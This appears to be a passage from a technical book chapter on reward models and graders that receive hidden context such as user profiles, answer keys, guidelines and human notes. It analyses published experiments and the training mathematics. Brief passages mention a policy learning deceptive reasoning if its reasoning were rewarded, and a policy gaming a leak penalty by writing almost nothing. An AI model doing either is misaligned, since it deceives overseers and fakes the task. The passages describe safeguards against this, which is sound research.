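The same arrangement can show which users the default answers suit. Gemini 1.5 Pro rated GPT-4o's default answers higher for Western, better-off, and young or middle-aged users than for other users. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.65 for age and 0.53 for culture but only 0.28 for income, so the finding about income is the weakest.

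### A user's history in place of a profile

Developers often have a log of a user's past requests instead of a description of the user. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether graders can use such a history. Its 2,830 questions come from a collection that pairs each question with the user's earlier posts and a list of points that the user wants covered. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that addressed the points and one that avoided them, and the grader has to choose the one that addressed them.

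Human raters gave both the preferred answers and the others high marks for accuracy and relevance. For addressing the user's own points, the preferred answers averaged between 4.8 and 4.9 out of 5, and the others about 1.5. The preferred answers also scored slightly higher on general helpfulness, so a grader has some basis for choosing them even without the user's history.

The best accuracy without any history was 75.94%, from Gemini 3 Flash on lifestyle questions. When the researchers added ten items from each user's history to the prompts of existing reward models and judges, accuracy fell. A history doesn't directly show what the user wants now, and reward models seldom see such material in training. The researchers then trained a separate model to turn the history into a list of what the user probably wanted, and gave the grader that list. This restored the lost accuracy and often raised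 it above the level without history.

Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly in 97.8% to 99.1% of cases when it received the true list of points. But it had written the answers from the same lists, so this resembles the label leakage on Chatbot Arena. The high accuracy shows that the labels are consistent with the lists, but doesn't show that a grader with a good profile could reach 98%.

Ma and colleagues also trained personalized reward models with and without a summary of the user's history. They tried five training methods on two sizes of Llama model. The table shows their results averaged over the three subject areas.

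| Method | 3B without summary | 3B with summary | 8B without summary | 8B with summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 70.4% | 68.5% | 59.2% | 61.1% |
| GPO | 64.0% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 65.3% |
| VPL | 54.9% | 56.3% | 64.2% | 66.6% |
| PAL | 58.6% | 52.7% | 49.9% | 55.3% |
| SynthesizeMe | 69.3% | 67.1% | 60.2% | 59.9% |

When each subject area is counted separately, the summary helped in 12 of 15 cases on the larger model and 5 of 15 on the smaller one. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.1 points on the larger model and fell by an average of 1.3 on the smaller. The comparison probably understates the value of user information because, at least in the Bradley–Terry version, the model without the summary still received other context about the user. Both results are still far below the 27.5-point gain with GPT-4 Turbo's profiles. Those profiles described the user's preferences directly,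 and the same model that wrote them also made the choices.

Reward models with higher benchmark accuracy did not reliably produce better policies. The researchers used six reward models, without profiles, to train a small policy and to pick the best of 16 answers. Across these six models, the rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and results was only 0.37 for training and 0.26 for picking answers, although the researchers describe accuracy as a faithful predictor. The reward model with the lowest accuracy, about 54% on average, came second in both tests.

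### Scores that change with the user's state of mind

A grader can change its scores in response to a profile without using the profile to compare answers. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) collected answers that GPT-4o wrote to 127 questions without any information about the user. Three reward models scored each answer without a profile and then with each of six psychological profiles, such as an anxious user who wants reassurance or an ambitious user who wants concrete steps.

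The same answers received different scores depending on the user's profile, and the profiles explained 7% to 30% of the variance in scores. For the anxious user, the reward model ArmoRM raised its scores by 0.76 standard deviations, while Skywork and DeBERTa lowered theirs by 1.12 and 1.08 respectively. Harry and colleagues conclude that reward models favour or penalise vulnerable users arbitrarily and that training would pass this on to policies.

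In the full results, Skywork's scores fell by 1.02 to 1.12 for all six profiles, and DeBERTa's fell by 0.89 to 1.16. This suggests a less alarming explanation, that both models reacted mainly to the presence of a profile and much less to its content. ArmoRM's increases varied more, from 0.31 to 0.77.

A shift of this kind may not affect training. If adding a profile lowers the scores of all answers to a prompt by 2, their average also falls by 2 and each answer keeps the same advantage. Bradley–Terry training doesn't determine the overall level of the scores, so a profile could raise one reward model's scores and lower another's while both still rank every pair of answers the same way. Harry and colleagues scored only one answer per question, so we can't tell from their data whether a profile changed any ranking.

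The shift would matter if a developer compared scores across users. For example, a developer who kept only answers above a fixed score for later training would discard more of the answers that Skywork scored with a profile than of those it scored without one.

Harry and colleagues propose that an answer should get the same score whoever the user is, just as a teacher's evaluation shouldn't suffer because the students are struggling. This makes sense if the score measures factual accuracy, but not if it measures how well an answer serves a particular person. For example, a full rewrite of a letter is worse for someone who must send it today.

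The rule also conflicts with part of their own test. They wrote 50 of the 127 questions so that an anxious user and a confident one should get different advice. On these questions, the profiles explained 22% to 60% of the variance in scores, compared with 3% to 23% on the other 77. Some of this variation may have been right, but nobody asked suitable users which answers they preferred, so the size of the error is unknown.

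A description of someone's lasting traits can easily miss what matters today, such as the deadline for a cover letter. From 5,001 Reddit posts by 1,667 people, Harry and colleagues estimate that about 74% of the variation in psychological scores is between posts by the same person. This estimate includes measurement error, which could be large, because their two methods of scoring a trait had an average correlation of only 0.06.

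### The profile-swap test

To find out whether a grader uses a profile or merely reacts to it, a developer can score the same two answers under two different profiles. For answers y₁ and y₂, let the gap under profile z be

gap(z) = r(x, z, y₁) − r(x, z, y₂)

The effect of swapping profile z₁ for profile z₂ is then gap(z₁) − gap(z₂). If a profile raises or lowers both scores by the same amount, that amount cancels out. Here are two invented graders for the cover letter, with the score of the light edit first and that of the rewrite second:

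| Profile in the grader's prompt | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 and 6 | 7 and 6 |
| Must send the letter today | 5 and 4 | 9 and 3 |
| Has three weeks | 5 and 4 | 3 and 9 |

Both graders break the rule that an answer's score should never depend on the user. Grader A lowers its scores whenever it gets a profile, but the gap between the two answers' scores stays at 1, so the swap has zero effect on it. Grader B's gap goes from +6 to −6, so the answer it prefers changes with the user's deadline.

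The test also needs cases in which the verdict should stay the same. One case could compare the light edit with a copy that misspells the employer's name, which is worse for both users. Another could change an irrelevant detail, such as the user's favourite sport. Irrelevant details are known to influence assistants. In an example from *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), a user who enjoys a house full of people asks for help with a moody cat. The model became much more likely to use words about parties and company, which it would otherwise hardly ever have used. Graders are often the same kind of model, so they may have the same weakness.

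The developer should decide in advance which verdicts ought to change, keep the profiles similar in length and tone, and vary the order of the answers. The results are easiest to interpret as two rates, how often verdicts changed when they should have and how often they changed when they shouldn't have. A single accuracy figure can hide missed changes. A grader that is right in 75% of paired cases may have changed its verdict with the profile on only half of the requests, and on the other half given both users the same verdict, which was right for only one of them.

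The RPR pairs already test whether a grader changes its verdict when swapping the context should change it. They have no matching set of cases where the verdict should stay the same, so a grader that changes its verdict too readily could still score well.

### Whose judgment supplies the label

Most of the labels in these experiments come from models. GPT-4 Turbo supplied them for RPR and for the five profiles. In Ma and colleagues' benchmark, the points to cover came from users' own posts, but the users never judged the answers. The Chatbot Arena votes come from users. On those votes, context that GPT-4 wrote without seeing the vote raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. GPT-4 guessed that context from the conversation, though, so the result is weak evidence of how much a real profile would add.

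*Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) compared a model judge with nine computer science students who used the same user profiles. The students made 419 judgments on pairs of answers, and the judge agreed with the majority of students in 90.14% of cases. This is good evidence that a model can interpret a profile much as other people do. However, the students were not the people in the profiles, and both they and the judge could have missed something the user cared about but the profile left out.

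*User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) avoids the leak in the Chatbot Arena experiment by building each person's profile from 80% of their ratings and having a language model predict the 20% left out. It then measures how far the predictions are from the real ratings and whether both produce the same ranking of competing recommendation systems.

Newer graders may well use profiles better than the graders in the older experiments did. Pitis and colleagues used a 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, and the models in Malaviya and colleagues' comparisons date from 2024. But a stronger grader does not fix the problem with the labels. For the cover letter, a convincing test would be to record each applicant's deadline and wishes, then show them the light edit and the rewrite and ask which they would rather have received.

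## Answer keys, guidelines and annotations shown only to the grader

A user profile describes the person asking, but the grader still has to work out which answer would serve that person. Other kinds of hidden context describe the answer itself. With an answer key, for example, the grader only has to compare the response to the key instead of solving the problem first.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the difference with a photo in which the wifi password is the solution of an integral. One model replies with only the correct number, while the other writes out a derivation and arrives at a wrong number. A grader that can't do the integral may well prefer the derivation, but a grader that has the correct number can easily tell which reply is right.

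### What the graders received

Zhou and colleagues used ordinary language models as graders, without training them for the job, and changed only what the graders could read.

| Hidden context | What it contains | How it was made |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | A correct answer or a full worked solution | People wrote it for the original dataset |
| Rating guidelines | What to reward and what to mark down | A model distilled them from rated answers, or the researchers wrote them |
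| Image caption | A detailed description of the picture in the question | Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote it and the researchers corrected it |
| Earlier ratings | People's verdicts on other answers to the same prompt, ideally with reasons | Left over from earlier tests, and usable as examples or as raw material for guidelines |

Guidelines can be very specific. In one of the paper's examples, the grader must check that the answer to a question about omelettes mentions adding a splash of cold water. Unlike reference answers, which suit questions with one correct result, guidelines can also cover open-ended requests.

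### RewardBench and the origin of its guidelines

On RewardBench, the graders received guidelines and no reference answers. The table shows pairwise accuracy.

| Grader | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.1% | 92.3% | 80.6% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| With guidelines | 94.4% | 96.6% | 89.7% | 94.7% | 96.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 82.1% | 92.2% | 63.5% | 87.7% | 85.1% |
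| With guidelines | 88.0% | 95.0% | 77.2% | 90.2% | 89.6% |

The best specially trained reward model on the leaderboard in February 2025 scored 95.1%, so the guidelines brought an untrained grader close to that score. Both graders improved most on Chat Hard, which contains adversarial prompts.

These gains are probably larger than a developer would see on new prompts, because the guidelines came from the benchmark itself. For each subset of Chat and Safety, Gemini 1.5 Pro read 20 rated answers and wrote guidelines, which the grader then applied to every prompt in that subset. The guidelines could therefore reflect preferences specific to the benchmark's labels.

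Zhou and colleagues checked the guidelines and found them generic enough, but the examples they printed seem too specific. The introduction to one set, for a Chat subset, describes it as guidance for prompts about inventing a language with alphanumeric words. Another set, for harmless questions that sound dangerous, mentions shooting a goal in football and blowing up a balloon, which look like the subset's own questions. For Chat Hard and Reasoning, the researchers wrote a single guideline by hand, knowing that these categories contain adversarial prompts.

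The result shows that a grader can apply a benchmark's standards once they are spelled out. Showing that guidelines improve grading in general would have required distilling them from some prompts and testing them on others. When Pitis and colleagues added one-line contexts stating only general standards to the same benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy barely changed.

### Reference answers against human raters

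Vibe-Eval, a set of 269 questions about images, is a better test because each question has a human-written reference answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo answered every question, and about five people rated each pair of answers on a seven-point scale. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the grader's ratings and the average human ratings. A correlation of 1 means both rank the pairs in the same order, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

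| Hidden context | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.280 | 0.275 |
| Guidelines only | 0.283 | 0.317 |
| Captions only | 0.323 | 0.346 |
| Reference answers only | 0.492 | 0.571 |
| All three | 0.578 | 0.638 |

A single human rater reached 0.55, so both graders did better than one person when the graders had everything. The comparison slightly favors the graders because they judged each pair eight times, in alternating order, which evens out random errors that remain in one person's vote. The human raters also had the reference answers, so graders and people may agree partly because they relied on the same text.

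Zhou and colleagues describe the guidelines in two ways, once as written to favour correctness over length and once as a model's summary of the human ratings for each prompt. A summary of the ratings would leak the label, so the safest figures are those for reference answers alone. With these, Pro (0.571) still slightly beats a single rater, but Flash (0.492) doesn't.

The hardest test used Olympiad problems from MathOdyssey, of which GPT-4 Turbo solves only about 10%. Experts compared 136 pairs of solutions, and five models graded the same pairs with and without the official solution. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved the most with the solution. Its correlation with the experts' judgments rose by 0.37, to 0.71. A program that checked only the final answer reached 0.60, and all five models exceeded that when given the official solution. On problems this hard, both answers are often wrong, and a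 final-answer check then gives a nearly complete proof the same score as nonsense. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written one of the two answers in every pair, so its own preferences could have influenced the result.

Zhou and colleagues studied such preferences on Vibe-Eval. For each known bias, they counted how many of Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors the model would also have made by following that bias alone. One error can fit several biases, so the columns do not add up to 100%.

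| Bias that would explain the error | Without hidden context | With hidden context |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the longer answer | 73.3% | 63.6% |
| Prefers its own answer | 43.3% | 45.5% |
| Prefers Markdown formatting | 20.0% | 9.1% |

They conclude that hidden context reduces the biases towards length and formatting but not the preference for the model's own answers. But the percentages are consistent with as few as 30 errors in the first column and 11 in the second, and with counts that small, all three changes could be due to chance. The percentages are also shares of the remaining errors. If the grader made fewer errors overall, as its higher correlation suggests, it may have wrongly favoured its own answers less often even though the share stayed the same. Still, these results give no sign that a reference answer eliminates self-preference. The reference shows the grader which answer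 is correct, but when both are correct or both are wrong, the grader can still choose according to its own preferences.

Each official solution was also turned into three hints for the models under test, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On maths problems that two Gemini models solved nearly 0% of the time without hints, the hints raised their accuracy to over 80%. The two models were easiest to tell apart with one or two hints, because both failed without hints and both succeeded with all three.

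### Safety rules in the grader's prompt

All of these experiments tested finished models, but OpenAI had already used a related kind of hidden context in training. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained its reasoning models o1 and o3-mini partly by giving a judge model OpenAI's safety specification and having it score answers to safety-relevant prompts. The specification defines which requests a model should answer, which it should refuse and which need a specially careful reply. It also covers style. For example, a refusal should contain a one-sentence apology and shouldn't advise the user to see a professional.

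The judge knew these rules only from its prompt. The detailed rules for one category, such as self-harm, are 5,000 to 10,000 tokens (roughly, word pieces) long, so the judge received the full rules only for the relevant category and summaries for the others. Some prompts also came with a label for the ideal response, which could be wrong. The researchers presented this label to the judge as something "another AI determined" and required it to say whether it agreed, so they could use unreliable labels without forcing the judge to follow them.

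The policy's prompt did not contain the specification, but the policy had already been trained to recall it. In that earlier stage, a model answered prompts that included the specification and reasoned about it in writing. The researchers then deleted the specification from the prompts and trained the policy on the remaining text. During reinforcement learning, they also hid the policy's written reasoning from the judge, because rewarding the reasoning directly might teach the policy to write deceptive reasoning.

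Guan and colleagues trained variants of a smaller model to separate the effects of the two stages. The variants with safety data in only the first stage or only in reinforcement learning had intermediate results, and the variant with safety data in both did best, although safety training in this experiment also made the model refuse more harmless requests. The result with safety data only in reinforcement learning suggests that a policy can learn rules from the scores of a grader that can read those rules.

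The released models are harder to compare. o1-preview, which was trained without this reward, followed the style rules for refusals 69% of the time, and o1 followed them 79% of the time. Adherence to the guidelines for careful replies about self-harm rose from 1% to 92%, but OpenAI had rewritten those guidelines between the two models, so o1-preview was graded on rules it was not trained on.

### Human notes on earlier answers

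A specification works if somebody can write the rules down, but it is hard to write rules for whether an email reveals too much, because that depends on who reads it and why. In one scenario from *PrivacyAlign*, an assistant has to request a $12,500 grant for a community health fair and look up the budget in the organisation's bank account. GPT-5.5 wrote a good request but included the account's current balance, which the funder didn't need to know.

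The dataset contains 1,350 scenarios like this, each with two model-written messages. Across the dataset, 599 people marked which messages leaked sensitive information and which left out something the task needed, chose the better message in each pair, and explained why. When the grader compares new messages for a scenario, it also reads the two original messages and all the notes on them. A note that the bank balance should not have been shared with the funder helps it judge any new message that mentions the balance. The grader's instructions describe the notes as guidance, not as the truth, because annotators overlook things and disagree.

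The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. With the notes, average agreement between four strong judges rose from 0.47 to 0.71 on leaks and from 0.25 to 0.44 on omissions. Judges who read the same notes might agree more without being more accurate, so a second test matters more. In it, the researchers compared the judges' labels with their own careful labels for 60 messages. On leaks, the judges' average agreement with the researchers' labels was 0.45 without notes and 0.54 with notes on the other message in the pair. It reached 0.59 when the judges also saw notes on the message they were judging, but those notes reveal the label. In training, nobody has annotated the new message, so 0.54 is more realistic. The annotators' majority vote scored 0.62.

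During training, the policy writes four messages per scenario, and the grader compares every pair in both orders, scoring each comparison from −2 to +2. A message's reward is its average margin over the other three. Messages less than half as long as the reference messages lose points, because otherwise the policy could avoid leaks by writing almost nothing.

The table shows what share of messages on the test scenarios neither leaked nor omitted anything important. The first alternative is a reward that searches the message for listed words and phrases. The second is a reward model that is trained on the same annotations but is no longer given the notes when it scores.

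| Policy | Before training | Word matching | Trained reward model | Judge with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.9% | 24.1% | 25.8% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3% | 25.7% | 18.4% | 28.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 19.1% | 21.9% | 26.1% | 32.6% |

The judge with notes gave the best result for every policy, though all remained far behind GPT-5.5's 63.2%. The grader and policy started as copies of the same model, and the grader stayed unchanged throughout, so the policy can't have improved by learning from a more capable model. When the same grader scored messages without the notes, training left the policy worse than it started. Since only the notes differed, this is the clearest evidence in this chapter that hidden context can decide whether training works.

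The comparison with the trained reward model is harder to interpret because that model had learned only from preferences and leak labels. Policies trained on it left out important information in about 60% of their messages, but a reward model that also learned from the omission labels and the written explanations might have done better. The judges who produced the final percentages also read human notes on the test scenarios, so they may share some blind spots with the training grader. The policies also improved on two outside benchmarks, though models had written the labels for those.

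### Weaker graders and stronger models

Developers and regulators want to check new models that may be better than any available grader. Developers can have people label a few answers correctly and use those labels to correct the bias in a judge's verdicts on a large number of answers. But *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no such statistical correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

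An answer key changes the premise of that result, because it can make the judge more accurate than the model on the questions the key covers. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) measured this effect in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*. Their 755 questions concern perovskite solar cells, and many ask for a figure such as the median efficiency across a large group of published devices. They computed the correct answers from a database of 45,441 device records. Qwen3-14B, working with six different search set-ups, produced 4,530 answers, about 20% of them correct. Three judges then graded the answers under three conditions, and the table gives their agreement (kappa) with the computed truth.

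| Judge | Question and answer only | With retrieved passages | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.557 | 0.576 | 0.982 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.087 | 0.226 | 0.673 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.112 | 0.248 | 0.621 |

Qwen3-8B, grading a larger model with the key, had a higher kappa than Claude Opus 5.5, a far more capable judge, had without it. Their raw agreement was the same, at about 85%, but their errors differed. Opus rejected 30.7% of the correct answers, while Qwen3-8B rejected 7.3% but accepted more of the wrong ones. Without a key, both Qwen judges gave the top rank among the six systems to one that used no sources and was right only 4.2% of the time.

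Opus's 0.982 is not very surprising, since the judge held the same key that defined the truth. It shows that a strong model can compare an answer with a key almost perfectly. The middle column is more informative because it shows that extra text in the prompt hardly helped Opus unless it contained the answer. Nobody can check a median over hundreds of papers from eight passages. On answers drawn from a database, Opus wrongly accepted 46.6% of the errors without extra text, 26.0% when it could read the database queries and their results, and 0.8% with the key.

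Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern on less numerical tasks. On Vibe-Eval, Gemini 1.5 Flash with reference answers did much better than the stronger Gemini 1.5 Pro without them (0.492 against 0.275). On the Olympiad problems, the fairly small Gemma 2 27B gained 0.36 from the official solutions, almost as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

An answer key lets a weaker grader oversee a stronger model wherever someone can get the answer another way. The person who writes the key may have more time or better data than the grader, or may have set the problem. Graders can also reuse one key for any number of answers from any number of models, which is useful because a policy produces a great many answers during training. But the method is limited by what the keys contain. There is no key for an open research problem, and a model that outdoes the experts who write the keys will eventually give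 correct answers that the keys don't include.

### When the key is wrong or too narrow

Answer keys contain errors even in careful work. Han and colleagues found that six of their 755 computed answers relied on suspect records, most of them from papers on solar cells tested under indoor light, where efficiencies are not comparable with those in sunlight. Excluding the six questions barely changed their results. In training, though, a grader that follows such a key would penalise the policy every time it got one of those questions right.

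In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether capable graders would notice an error in the answer key and overrule it. They replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones. For instance, they might replace the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon with Jens Lehmann. Thirteen judges had to say whether an answer matched the given reference, regardless of their own beliefs.

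Many judges relied on their own knowledge when it conflicted with the reference. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% with random wrong ones. A judge that rejected every answer would have scored 50%, and the judges' most common error was rejecting answers that matched the false reference. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones, but a version of Qwen-3-30B that reasons before it answers scored 85.2% with the wrong references, while the version that doesn't scored 49.3%. Detailed instructions, worked examples and requests to think step by step did not solve the problem.

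Lee and colleagues treat this as a failure, and it is one for a grader that is supposed to apply a key. But it also protects against bad keys. GPT-4o would often not have rewarded a false answer that matched the reference, whereas GPT-5 usually would have. Which behaviour is better depends on whether the key or the grader is more likely to be right. When a weak grader assesses a strong model, it should be the key, since otherwise there would be little reason to supply one. A grader that relies on its own outdated or mistaken information instead will then do worst on the questions for which it needs the key.

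Developers without answer keys sometimes ask the judge to write its own reference answer before it grades. According to *Do Before You Judge* (2025), this helps the judge spot wrong answers when its own answer is right. When its own answer is wrong, its grading gets worse because it marks down answers that may be correct. The method therefore fails on questions the judge can't solve, where a key would have been most useful.

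An answer key can also be correct but too narrow. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a model judge with human raters on GPT-4o's answers to statute questions with official answers. Of all the answers, the judge accepted only 0.9% that the raters considered wrong, but it rejected 10.8% that they considered correct, or about one in seven of the correct answers. Some of these rejected answers agreed with the official answer but gave less detail.

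The problem grows with the number of good answers a question has. One question in the dataset released with *No Free Labels* asks for a comparison of three accounting methods for reporting a stake in another company. A single reference can cover only some of the differences, and a grader that looks for those will mark down an equally sound comparison that covers others. In their prompt for Vibe-Eval, Zhou and colleagues reduce this risk by describing the reference as one example of an excellent answer, but they also tell the grader that good answers should ideally mimic it.

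For requests like the cover letter, a reference answer also makes an unstated assumption about the user. If the reference is a light edit, the grader will mark down every full rewrite, including those for users who wanted one. The developer then needs a separate reference for each kind of user, or a user profile that shows when the reference doesn't apply.

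## What a policy learns from a score that depends on hidden facts

During training, the policy answers the same request x for users who want different things. Since it can't see z, the best it can do is choose replies that score well on average across the users who might have sent x.

### The average that training maximizes

Write π(y | x) for the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x. Leaving out the KL penalty, the policy's average score on the prompt is

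Σ_z p(z | x) · Σ_y π(y | x) · r(x, z, y)

The policy's probabilities don't depend on z, so we can swap the two sums:

Σ_y π(y | x) · r̄(x, y), where r̄(x, y) = Σ_z p(z | x) · r(x, z, y)

Here r̄(x, y) is the expected reward, which is the answer's score averaged over the hidden contexts possible given x. Similarly, Ebi and colleagues prove that in tasks with many steps, a reward that uses extra information averages out to the expected reward given only what the policy has observed.

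A grader without z that computed r̄ exactly would therefore favour the same answers as a grader with z. Hidden context helps because real graders don't compute this average. A prompted judge tends to assume one kind of user, and a reward model trained on comparisons counts wins instead of averaging utility. Computing r̄ would also require knowing how common each kind of user is among people who send the prompt. A grader with a profile only has to judge the answer for one user at a time, and training averages the scores across users.

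The same process lets the policy learn from clues in the prompt. If letters that mention a closing date usually come from people in a hurry, light edits will score better on those letters than on others, and the policy can learn to edit them more lightly. This works only if the profiles fit the prompts. If a developer pairs letters with randomly invented profiles, the policy learns only how common each kind of invented user is.

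The other source of gains is conversation. If the policy can ask about the deadline, the user's reply becomes part of what it sees, and p(today | x) moves from 0.7 to nearly 1 or nearly 0. In training, the simulated user's reply and the final score must be based on the same z so that they refer to the same deadline.

### Guess, hedge or ask

Suppose the grader scores replies to the cover letter from 0 to 1. The compromise reply is a light edit with a few notes on structure. Asking the user a question first loses 0.1 points because it takes their time.

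| Reply | Must send today (70%) | Has weeks (30%) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light edit | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Full rewrite | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Compromise | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Ask, then write the reply that fits | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A policy that can ask users what they want should learn to do so. If it can reply only once, it should learn to write the light edit every time, which completely fails the 30% of users who want a rewrite. The KL penalty may keep some of the other replies in use, but the score itself gives the policy no incentive to produce a rewrite 30% of the time.

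The result changes if the grader penalizes wrong guesses. Suppose it gives −1 instead of 0 to a reply that doesn't suit the user. The light edit now averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the compromise scores higher, at 0.6.

In general, let p be the probability that the guess is right, c the penalty for a wrong guess and h the value of a safe reply. A guess is worth p − (1 − p)c, which is more than h only if

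p > (h + c) / (1 + c)

| Penalty for a wrong guess | Guess instead of compromising (h = 0.6) if p is above | Guess instead of asking (h = 0.9) if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 90% |
| 1 | 80% | 95% |
| 3 | 90% | 97.5% |

How often a trained policy guesses therefore depends on both its users and how the grader spaces its scores. A grader that scores from 1 to 10 may give a 2 both to a reply that is merely unhelpful and to one that makes the user miss a deadline. Pairwise accuracy wouldn't reveal this, because the grader could still rank the right reply first for every user. A developer who wants the policy to ask rather than guess should compare the scores of wrong guesses with those of safe replies.

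### Comparing answers within a group

Group-relative training compares each answer with others to the same prompt, so it matters whether the grader scored them all for the same user. Suppose two types of user are equally common, and the policy's answers average 0.8 with the lenient type and 0.3 with the demanding type. A group scored for one type is centred on that type's average, while an evenly mixed group is centred on 0.55.

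| Answer | Advantage among answers scored for the same type | Advantage in a mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 0.4 by a demanding user | +0.1 | −0.15 |
| Scored 0.7 by a lenient user | −0.1 | +0.15 |

In the mixed group, training discourages an answer that was better than usual for its user and encourages one that was worse. These errors cancel in the long run because the policy doesn't see z, so any answer is as likely to be paired with a lenient user as with a demanding one. Both arrangements are unbiased in principle, apart from a constant factor that arises because the average includes each answer's own score.

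Scores in the mixed group are noisier, though. If scores for one type have a standard deviation of 0.1, their variance is 0.01. Mixing the types adds 0.25² = 0.0625, which makes the variance about seven times as large. The developer should therefore use one z for all the answers in a group and draw a new z for each group, in the right proportions.

Sharing one z within a group still leaves some noise. A group scored for a user in a hurry pushes the policy towards light edits, and a group scored for a user who has weeks pushes it back towards rewrites. If the policy writes only one reply, the developer can remove this noise too by having the grader score every answer under both profiles and weighting the scores 70 to 30. This takes more grading but no extra answers from the policy. It doesn't work with a simulated user, because each conversation took place under only one of the profiles.

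A further complication comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the most common method of this kind, which also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. This gives extra weight to users whose scores are close together. In an earlier example, 60% of users valued answer A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, while the other 40% valued A at 0 and B at 1. Take a group with two copies of each answer:

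| Users | Advantage of A without dividing | Advantage of A after dividing |
|---|---|---|
| 60% who slightly prefer A | +0.05 | +1 |
| 40% who strongly prefer B | −0.5 | −1 |
| Weighted average | −0.17 | +0.2 |

Without the division, training favours B because it has the higher average value. The division makes each group's preference count equally, however strong it is, so training favours A instead. This discards the information about strength of preference that the developer obtained by giving the grader hidden context and collecting graded scores. Using one divisor for all users, or none, avoids this.

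*PB-GRPO* subtracts the average score for each prompt, as ordinary GRPO does, but calculates the standard deviation over all users who share a hidden preference. After training with this method on 128 simulated users with 32 kinds of preference, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was tested on 100 new ones. It satisfied the user in 63.8% of conversations, compared with 54.6% for ordinary GRPO and 38.5% for a method that normalizes over the whole batch.

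This ranking fits the argument about noise, but the experiment was small, and the same model judged success, supplied the reward and played the users. The method also doesn't solve the problem in the table, because A still scores higher when the 60% and the 40% each have their own standard deviation. In these conversations the policy could try to discover each user's preference, so it had less need to choose one answer for everybody.

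### Teaching the average to a second grader

A developer can also use the informed scores to train a reward model that doesn't see z. The grader scores many answers with the profiles in its prompt, and the developer then trains the reward model to predict those scores from x and y alone. The next chapter covers SOTOPIA-RL, which trains social agents with distilled scores of this kind.

The fitting rule decides what the second model learns. For the light edit, 70% of the scores are 1 and 30% are 0. If the model predicts m for all of them, its average squared error is

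0.7 · (1 − m)² + 0.3 · m²

The error is smallest at m = 0.7, the expected reward. This is the least-squares result from an earlier chapter. A reward model with enough data and capacity therefore recovers r̄(x, y), and the policy trained on it gets a score that no longer depends on which user it draws.

However, the answers in the training data must not depend on z. Suppose the developer takes light edits from old conversations in which most users had said they were in a hurry, and removes those remarks from x. If 90% of the light edits went to users who had said this, the model will learn a score of 0.9. That score estimates how well light edits did for the people who received them, but the new policy should be trained on how well they would do for everyone who sends the request.

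### Copying a teacher that knows the answer

Hidden context can also go to a teacher that the policy imitates. Suppose a teacher knows every user's deadline and always writes the right reply. A policy that copies it sees the same request followed by a light edit 70% of the time and by a rewrite 30% of the time, so it learns to produce the two replies in those proportions. Its expected reward is

0.7 · 0.7 + 0.3 · 0.3 = 0.58

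The policy would score 0.7 by always making the light edit, which is better than it does by copying a perfect teacher. With a penalty of 1 for wrong guesses, the mixture scores only 0.16, while the compromise still scores 0.6.

This loss is called the imitation gap, and it also appears in robotics and game-playing. In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) prove that a student copying an informed teacher learns the teacher's behaviour averaged over everything the student can't see. Their example has four doors. The first opens with a code that the student can learn by trial and error, and opening it gives a reward of 1. Of the other three, one gives a reward of 2 and two give −2, and the good door changes every time. The teacher knows which door is good and always opens it. The student learns to pick one of the three at random, for an average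 reward of −2/3.

Copying first and training on rewards later doesn't help either. The teacher never touches the coded door, so the student would have to unlearn the habit it copied and then find the code by chance. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024), which studies the same problem, notes that an informed expert never demonstrates exploration. In the cover letter example, the most valuable reply is to ask about the deadline, but a teacher that already knows the deadline has no reason to ask, so the policy can't learn that reply by copying.

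### Self-distillation with a privileged teacher

Since 2026, many researchers have used this kind of copying on language models, in a method called on-policy self-distillation. One copy of the model, the student, attempts a problem. A second copy, the teacher, receives the problem, the worked solution and the student's attempt so far, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at each point in the attempt. The method is appealing because the student gets feedback on every token instead of one score at the end.

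Feng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *PAST*, split the training loss into two parts. Write q_z for the teacher's probabilities given z, q̄ for their average over z, and π for the student's probabilities:

average loss = E[ KL(q_z ‖ q̄) ] + E[ KL(q̄ ‖ π) ]

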